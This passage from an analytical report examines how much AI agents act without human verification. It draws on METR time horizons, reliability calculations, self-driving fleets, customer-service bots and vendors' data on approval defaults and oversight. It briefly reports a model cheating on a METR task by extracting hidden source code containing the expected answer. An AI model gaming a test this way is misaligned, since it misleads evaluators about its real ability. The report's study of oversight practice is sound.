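The calculation is weak evidence. Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gained, and his claim that each nine takes equal work was an impression from one project. Even if each nine does take equal work, it may not take equal time. AI companies now spend far more on agents than any carmaker spent on self-driving software in 2017, and the jump Karpathy saw in coding agents took about two months.

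Karpathy also limited the argument to jobs where failure has serious consequences. He thought it applied to production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, but not to much "vibe coding", casual programming in which the user barely looks at the code. Patel objected that much of the effort in self-driving went into perception and common sense, and today's models already have a good deal of both. Moving an agent into a new line of work might therefore be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of these abilities the models already had, because they still had many gaps, but he readily agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

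Patel raised another difference that makes agents look harder. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake roughly every seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner, because it produces code continuously.

### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known benchmark result for agents is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time skilled people need to do the task. To estimate it, METR times paid professionals on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks several times, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

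In the questions and answers in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from newcomers to each project, so a two-hour task may take an experienced employee much less time.

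In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours, according to a post on modelling assumptions by METR (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list and noted that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The latest value is therefore best read as at least 16 hours, with no reliable upper bound. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for models since 2023.

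METR's estimate of how quickly agents' time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters who extend the trend to date future abilities rely mainly on the doubling time, while judging what an agent can do today requires the less certain horizon estimate.

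There are few good measurements of the newest models. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January set, 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit, although the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. The same month METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. In one task the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities had also become harder to measure.

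### From half the time to 99% of the time

Few employers would leave an agent unchecked on work it gets right half the time. The length of task it completes 99% of the time would tell them more, and there is a simple way to estimate it. Assume that the agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of the task, as the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Then success falls by half with each further horizon's length, much as a radioactive sample decays, and

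99% horizon = 50% horizon × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 50% horizon / 69.

An agent with a five-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of about four minutes at 99%. Five hours contains 69 stretches of a little over four minutes, and an agent that gets through each stretch 99% of the time gets through all 69 half the time. By the same calculation, a 16-hour horizon becomes 14 minutes.

These figures are illustrative, and the constant failure rate they assume is only roughly true. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, so a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at nearly four hours. METR's estimate was a little over one hour, so the model failed on shorter tasks more often than a constant rate would predict.

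METR uses a different curve, in which the horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Extrapolating that curve to 99% gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 15 to 20 seconds, which is hard to believe. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and lower the 99% estimate. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. With those values, the 99% horizon is about four minutes. The estimate could therefore be seconds or minutes, depending on how one treats a few odd failures. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one properly would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

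Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty over part of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly differed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, a 30-minute task would have fifteen times as many chances for failure as a 2-minute one.

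Differences in an agent's reliability among tasks of similar length probably matter most to someone deciding where to use it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer whose work resembles the first group could rely on the agent for hours at a stretch, and a four-minute limit would be far too strict. But the employer has to find out which group the work belongs to, and an average won't show that.

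### Test tasks and real work

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs have neither. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

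OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in its researchers' actual work, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That figure is an average, and success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of the work on code that serves models to users. Someone who saw only the training-run checks would think the agents were nearly ready to work unsupervised.

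The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark horizons bear little relation to work of this kind. He compared horizons at 80% success for the same models and found that the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His ratios imply that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

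Naam's comparison is rougher than the ratios suggest. He estimated the benchmark side from a general index of capability because METR has not directly measured the newest models, and critics note that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even a several-fold error would leave a large gap. The gap also fits OpenAI's own results. With a constant failure rate, 46% success on three-hour tasks would mean 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes, so the 12-minute figure again suggests more failures on short tasks than a constant rate would produce.

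A pilot should therefore establish how much checking the agent needs on this particular work, because accuracy alone doesn't show that. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this, developed at the AI company Scale AI and tried on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent gives a verdict and states its confidence, and a rule accepts the confident verdicts and refers the others to a clinician. The procedure looks for the cheapest rule that meets a chosen reliability target, fixes that rule, and tests it on new cases.

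GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, so Sonnet 5 was evidently better at identifying its own errors. The 76% target was less than four points above each agent's unaided accuracy, and few hospitals would accept it. The study also used past cases rather than a live pilot, and an agent can pass a firm's tests and still fail in use.

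### Self-driving cars

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early car from the Google project that became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020, but did not take paying passengers onto freeways without a driver until late 2025.

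By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. In October 2025 Karpathy called deployments of driverless cars "pretty minimal". That description no longer fits Waymo's service, but the service is still well short of his standard that people no longer need to get a driving licence.

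That same month, the service moved back a stage on freeways. Several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued city rides. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), by the motoring site Carscoops.

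The freeway failures show a weakness in calculations that assume each step fails independently. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles an unfamiliar road layout, the next is likely to do the same. A thousand copies of one agent can likewise have a very low average error rate and still make their errors together. A regulator who sees several cars make the same mistake has reason to act, whatever the average is.

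These cars may also rely on human help. Karpathy suspected that "there's more human-in-the-loop than you might expect", because companies had moved the person out of the car to somewhere passengers can't see, though he stressed that he didn't know how Waymo's system works. Waymo says a car that meets something confusing can send a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path, while the car's software keeps making the driving decisions. Practice has varied a great deal between companies. In 2023 the New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, then owned by General Motors, intervened remotely every two and a half to five miles. Cruise employed about one and a half workers for each car.

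When a car requests help and waits for a remote worker's answer before moving, the worker has verified that decision. Merely watching a screen while the car drives doesn't verify each turn, and most manoeuvres happen too quickly for that anyway. So nearly all of a Waymo car's individual actions go unverified, but some rides include a verified one, and the fleet as a whole depends on people being available. A company that claims "no human" therefore needs to specify whether it means individual actions, whole rides or the fleet. The most useful number to publish with that claim would be how often the cars request help.

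### Customer service

When a company lets an agent answer customers directly, each reply takes effect as soon as the customer reads it, and nobody at the company has approved it. On the strict reading of the forecast, these replies go out without human verification, and businesses have sent millions of them.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the most famous claim. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The 700 figure is a conversion from the number of chats, so it doesn't show that 700 people lost their jobs or that customers got what they needed.

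In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant stayed in service, although many commentators treated the change as the failure of the whole experiment. That November the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. These figures are self-reported, but together they indicate an agent in sustained use for routine questions, with people handling what it can't, so both the original announcement and the reports of its collapse were exaggerated.

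Suppliers usually report a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent finishes without human help. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, reported an average of about two-thirds in late 2025. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The second condition includes satisfied customers as well as those who gave up or left believing something false. Intercom charges for each resolution, so its income is tied to results as it defines them. Because the resolution rate measures only how often conversations end without human help, an audit would be needed to establish how many answers were right.

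Jake Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot could have counted as resolved. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets, but the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page explaining that policy.

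In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, both static pages and chatbot answers, and found that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot predated ChatGPT. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the software works, so it would apply at least as well to a modern agent.

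Air Canada reached the last stage of deployment without choosing to, and the sum involved helps explain why companies leave such replies unread. Suppose that checking a reply takes a person two minutes and costs 67 cents, and that one reply in a thousand leads to an $800 loss. Errors then cost an average of 80 cents per reply. If checking catches half of them, it saves 40 cents per reply but costs 67. A company with those costs would let the agent answer alone, knowing that some answers are wrong. If each loss were $80,000, checking would save $40 per reply, and the company would have someone read every reply even though the agent's error rate was the same.

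## What product records show about autonomy in use

Companies that sell agents can partly measure how often users let the agents act alone, because instructions, pauses and actions pass through the companies' systems. The most detailed count so far is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, so it describes weaker agents than those on sale in December 2026.

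### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so it can follow a session from the first instruction to the last, but nearly all of those sessions are programming. API traffic covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but it arrives as separate requests that Anthropic can't reliably join into sessions. For API customers, Anthropic therefore studied tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message.

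Suppose a travel company's agent looks up a booking, drafts a refund and sends it, and a clerk reads every draft before it goes out. Anthropic might sample the call that drafts the refund, along with the conversation up to that point, and never learn that the clerk checks it.

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, so the company used Claude to classify how complex each task was, how risky each action was, and whether a person seemed to be involved. Anthropic checked these classifications against internal data where it could.

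### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Turn duration is the time an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then falling somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests the fall came from a changing mix of users, as their number doubled between January and mid-February, and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

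Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, so someone who gives Claude Code 50 instructions every working day would see one about once a month. Turn lengths at nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level. That may hide some change, because if many cautious beginners joined, they would pull the figures down even if each existing user was delegating more.

A long turn shows that nobody had to step in, but the user may have watched the whole time or read every line afterwards. After a 45-second turn, the user can accept the code without reading it. Turn length also falls when a faster model does the same work, or when an agent splits the work among several copies of itself.

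### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they have little reason to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off approval prompts can stop the agent before it finishes only by interrupting. If Claude starts rewriting the wrong file, the new user can decline the edit, but the experienced user has to notice it and stop Claude. Relying on interruptions takes much less clicking than approving each step, but it works only if the user is watching, and the first few changes may already have been made.

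Anthropic interprets experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The reasons for interruptions only partly support this. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and they may or may not be watching closely during those turns.

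The rise in auto-approval may reflect growing trust, but it may also arise because heavy users were more willing to delegate from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of these stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking needless questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

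### Agents that other companies build

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the traffic. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes saw a person where there was none. It could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for an instruction from the agent's user. At least a quarter of the calls in the sample, about 270,000, therefore probably came from agents with no person visible in the exchange. "In the loop in some way" is also a looser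 standard than human verification, since a person can take part in the exchange without examining the action.

For the forecast, the most important calls are those that are both irreversible and unattended. Anthropic's post gives the share of each separately. If the two properties were unrelated, about 0.2% of calls would have both, or roughly 2,000 in the sample. The true number could be much lower, because sensible designers have a person check irreversible steps, or much higher, because businesses automate customer email so that nobody has to read it.

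Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and Anthropic thinks complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users.

Claude also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and grouped similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy, meaning the agent mostly appeared to follow explicit instructions, and 4.4 for risk.

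Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Because these are shares of calls, the share of Anthropic's customers building coding agents might be far below half. A coding agent may edit and test files hundreds of times to finish one job, while a booking agent needs only a handful of calls.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the gap a deployment overhang. If the gap is large, autonomous use could spread quickly without better models, since people would only have to change their settings. The idea is plausible, but Anthropic words it more confidently than the evidence supports.

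Anthropic first argues that if capability alone determined how long Claude works, the longest turns should have lengthened abruptly with each new model. Instead, they lengthened steadily. But Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and people need time to find out what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in capability could also appear as a steady rise.

Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of the earlier interventions may have been unnecessary, which would support an overhang. But the figures could also be explained by better models needing less help, and Anthropic released stronger models during those months.

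Anthropic compares its turn durations with METR's 50% time horizon, which is measured in human working time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable. If a person would need five hours to build a data-import tool and the agent builds it in 40 minutes without stopping, METR would count a five-hour task and Anthropic would record a 40-minute turn. The two figures can therefore differ more than sevenfold even when the agent has no unused ability.

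METR's tests also have no user to interrupt and no damage to repair. How much autonomy a model "can handle" depends on how much failure its user can accept. By Ord's half-life estimate, a five-hour horizon shrinks to minutes at 99% reliability, so a user who needs 99% and hands over only short tasks leaves very little of the model's ability unused.

A direct test would give a random half of users more autonomy with the same model and compare the results. Anthropic did something fairly close to this in August, when it changed the default for some subscriptions on a fixed date but not for others.

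### Automatic review becomes the default

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve its actions by default, which takes a good deal of their time. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Many users had stopped approving actions long before the default changed. Anthropic reported, alongside data from June 2026, that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Most of these rules seem to have been very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows practically anything, because a Python program can delete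 files or send them elsewhere.

On August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began to use the automated reviewer unless the user had chosen another default. Hall (2026) confirmed the switch that day in *PSA*, on the technology site 9to5Mac. On October 22, Anthropic announced that the same default would reach most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending it beyond programmers to people who use Claude for office work.

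The record is less clear for large organisations. In August Anthropic kept automatic review optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, and planned to make it their default within about a month. In its October update, Anthropic still described the Enterprise change as upcoming and promised to email administrators first. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes automatic review as the default on every plan by mid-November, but Anthropic's own announcement still lists it as optional for Enterprise. The change was probably under way by mid-November and may have been complete. Administrators can also set a different default or turn the feature off, so the official default doesn't show what a particular organisation's engineers use.

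The new default removed a human check for users who had been approving each command, though probably a weak one, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers stopped. It also added an automated check for users who had been bypassing all checks and accepted the switch. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted automatic review because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards the bypass mode. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action. Automatic review also sets aside rules that would let any code run. The change therefore reduced human verification but increased checking overall, though Anthropic's figures don't show by how much in either case.

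The new default also makes auto-approval harder to interpret. Before August, users had to choose to turn off the prompts, but a new user in December may never have seen them. If the next study finds that beginners let Claude Code run unprompted in most sessions, the default will explain much of the increase. The 25% bypass figure is not a continuation of the earlier 20% and 40%, because it counts sessions that start in one particular mode, across all users.

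### What other agents do by default

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described its Codex agent as working inside a sandbox, usually limited to the current project's files, with network access off. Codex runs commands freely inside the sandbox and asks for permission to go beyond it. The user reviews these requests by default but can hand them to an automated reviewer. For its own staff, OpenAI combines a stricter sandbox policy with a looser approval policy. It requires the sandbox, turns on the automated reviewer and restricts which websites the agent can reach.

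Even in the manual setting, most actions run without human approval because they stay inside the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustrative example of 10,000 actions, automatic review cut the requests that reached a person from 720 to three, a 240-fold reduction that is in line with OpenAI's general estimate of roughly 200-fold. But as with Nuro's overnight code, sandboxed work affects nobody else until someone adopts it.

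*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) is the best outside survey of such settings. It covers 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, and places them on the five-level scale described earlier, from level 1, where the user operates the agent, to level 5, where the user only observes it. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents reached levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing an agent, and often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running. On six of the 13 business platforms, an event such as a new email could trigger an agent to do a whole task without human involvement.

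| Product | What happens by default | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Pro, Max and Team) | An automated reviewer allows or blocks riskier actions | August 2026 |
| Codex | The agent runs freely in a sandbox; the user approves steps outside it | May 2026 |
| ChatGPT Agent | The user approves sensitive steps, such as paying at a checkout | December 2025 |
| Perplexity Comet, a browser agent | The agent carries out the whole task once it has the request | December 2025 |
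| HubSpot Breeze, a business platform | The user approves actions, but agents triggered by events can run without approval | December 2025 |

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and letters to the developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. Their findings therefore show what each product permits, which can differ greatly from how people use it. According to its documentation in early 2026, Claude Code asked before running commands, but by about June a quarter of sessions started with those checks off. The levels also don't show what share of all agents is highly autonomous, because Staufer and colleagues included only products at level 2 or above and left out companies' internal systems.

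Developers publish little about safety. The index has eight safety fields for each product, covering matters such as sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents. Of the 240 entries, 135 were empty. Business platforms had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, although their agents are among those most likely to run unattended. For four products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent, and 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a limit. An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, so the safeguard may still exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

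### Tasks that agents finish unaided

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers come closer to measuring independent work. OpenAI estimated that in October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). EconoTimes describes the hours as estimates of human effort. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

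"Unaided" here means that nobody helped during the task. A researcher can still read the result and reject it. OpenAI wrote in its September report that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. If an agent completes 46% of tasks unaided, the other 54% fail or need help, so a researcher has reason to check the results to find out which are which.

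For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task up to July had succeeded, and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. Those are probably the cases where a person's judgement matters most. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

In a similar-sounding measure, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did nearly all of the work alone, but a person could still verify it before it took effect. The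 26% is also a share of working time, partly based on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% to judge which company's agents are more independent.

In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. No one can follow that much activity in a working day, so researchers cannot approve every step. They could still review the output carefully, because some of that time may be spent waiting for experiments and a long run can produce a one-page result.

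Errors in an agent's finished work can also surface after release. On October 6 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Many of the results came with formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, but most work that companies give to agents has no equivalent check.

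### What company records leave out

The largest gap in the records is that they miss review that happens later. A law firm's agent can look entirely independent in Anthropic's API traffic even if a solicitor reads every letter before sending it, which would make agents seem more autonomous than they are. Claude also tends to infer human involvement where there is none, which makes agents seem less autonomous. Nobody has measured either error well enough to say which is larger, so the true share of verified actions could be higher or lower than 73%.

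Some of the recorded actions happened only in tests. Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were executed, and it believes that many apparent attempts to steal data were security evaluations. Tests don't count as deployment, and they are probably most common among the riskiest actions, which matter most to anyone worried about unsupervised agents.

Anthropic's counts also cover only its own models. Most products in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and OpenAI's and Google's customers may use agents for different work. If Claude is especially popular with programmers, programming could account for a smaller share of OpenAI's and Google's traffic.

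The companies also have a stake in the results. Anthropic's February study advised against rules that make people approve every action, saying they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Six months later, Anthropic dropped that requirement from its own default. The advice may well be right, and Anthropic disclosed in footnotes that its figures for human involvement were probably too high. But it earns more when customers give agents more work, and it chose which measures to publish. Outside scrutiny is also limited. The Rundown AI reports that when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

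Anthropic's customers can collect some of the data that Anthropic uses to measure autonomy, although Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, remarked that Anthropic's access gives it measures nobody else has. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records from companies' use of Claude Code with their activity on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. Linking the two could show whether a person reviewed the code produced in a long turn, which the turn's length alone can't show. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest, and it has data from only some companies.

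## What surveys of organisations show, and why they disagree

Company records can't show whether a solicitor reads a letter written by an AI agent before sending it, but researchers can ask the firm. Many surveys have now asked similar questions, and the reported share of companies whose agents work without human checks ranges from zero to more than half. Much of this variation comes from how the surveys worded the question and whom they counted.

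### Ten steps before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley, IBM Research and several other institutions, is the most detailed study of how companies build and check their agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, basing their main survey results on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They report in their summary that 68% of these agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation.

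Both figures rest on far fewer than 86 answers, because every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps, and about 41 of them chose ten or fewer. It asked how many steps the agent could take before it required "user input", which is not the same as verification. A customer service agent might look up an order, write a reply, send it and wait for the customer's next message. It needs user input after three steps, even though nobody at the company has read the reply. About 40% of the deployed systems mainly served outside customers.

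The 74% is 23 people out of 31, all of whom had agreed to answer extra questions at the end. Respondents could tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, and 23 ticked at least one human method. The human methods included expert review, but also red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. We can't tell from this whether the 23 relied on human methods more than on others, or whether someone read each output before it took effect.

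The interviews are more informative. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had set the agent's sequence of tasks in advance, and only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox. One agent recommended fixes for failing systems and left engineers to carry them out. However, teams that used an AI model to grade answers, including one that automated insurance work, sent the doubtful answers to experts and checked only a random sample of the rest. Such a team can truthfully say it has a human in the loop even though many of its agent's answers go out unread.

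Pan and colleagues ran their interviews from April to November 2025 and their survey from July to October. The teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all older than the models that changed Karpathy's mind about coding agents that December. Limits on steps have probably loosened since then, at least in programming, where a single job can take an agent hundreds of steps. Another reason for the limits may have changed less, which is that teams outside programming often had no quick way to find out whether an agent was right. An error in an insurance case, for example, might surface only as a later financial loss. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and Berkeley events, and they advise against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

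### How 27% becomes 56%

The technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers whether their organisation would let an agent make a code or system change in production (live use) based on automated tests alone, a question much closer to the strict forecast. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gave the August result as 56%. The full set of answers looks rather different. The head counts here are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

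| Answer | Share of all 140 | People | Share of the 118 whose organisations deploy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already allows this for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 38 | 32% |
| Is building towards it within 12 months | 20% | 28 | 24% |
| Rules it out for the foreseeable future | 35% | 49 | 42% |
| Deploys no autonomous agents | 16% | 22 | – |
| Unsure | 2% | 3 | 3% |

VentureBeat got 56% by first dropping the 22 people whose organisations deploy no autonomous agents, which left 118. It then counted the 38 who already allowed unreviewed changes together with the 28 who were planning to, and 66 out of 118 is 56%. Plumb explains both steps, and each is defensible. But someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that 56% of companies let agents make unreviewed changes today, which is twice the true figure for the sample.

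Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The 27% shows how common the practice was among all respondents, and the 32% shows how organisations with agents treat them. The 56% combines current practice with plans, so it is useful only if companies tend to carry out those plans.

If the 140 people were a random sample, the margin of error on 27% would be about 7 points either way. They weren't, so the real error could be larger. People who follow AI news closely enough to answer a survey about agent reliability probably work at companies that use agents more than most.

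A company can also answer "yes" because of a single low-risk agent, so a company whose agent may correct typos on a help page counts the same as one whose agent may alter the billing system. The question comes closer than most to testing for human verification, but it doesn't measure how much work goes unverified.

### A fall of 19 points in a month

The figure equivalent to the 56% was 75% in VentureBeat's July survey. Over the same month, among respondents at organisations that deploy agents, the share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, an increase Plumb calls statistically significant.

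A significance test estimates how often two random samples from the same population would differ this much by chance. VentureBeat surveyed two separate groups of volunteers, so a different mix of volunteers could produce the whole change even if no company changed its policy. Plumb acknowledges that the surveys don't necessarily establish a change across the market, but still describes "a meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations". VentureBeat would have needed to survey the same organisations twice to show that.

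Plumb can answer one version of this objection. People with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% of the July group to 53% of the August group. Among those whose organisations deploy agents, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%. In both months these buyers were more likely than average to allow or plan such changes, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall share. The groups could still have differed in industry, company size or recent bad experiences.

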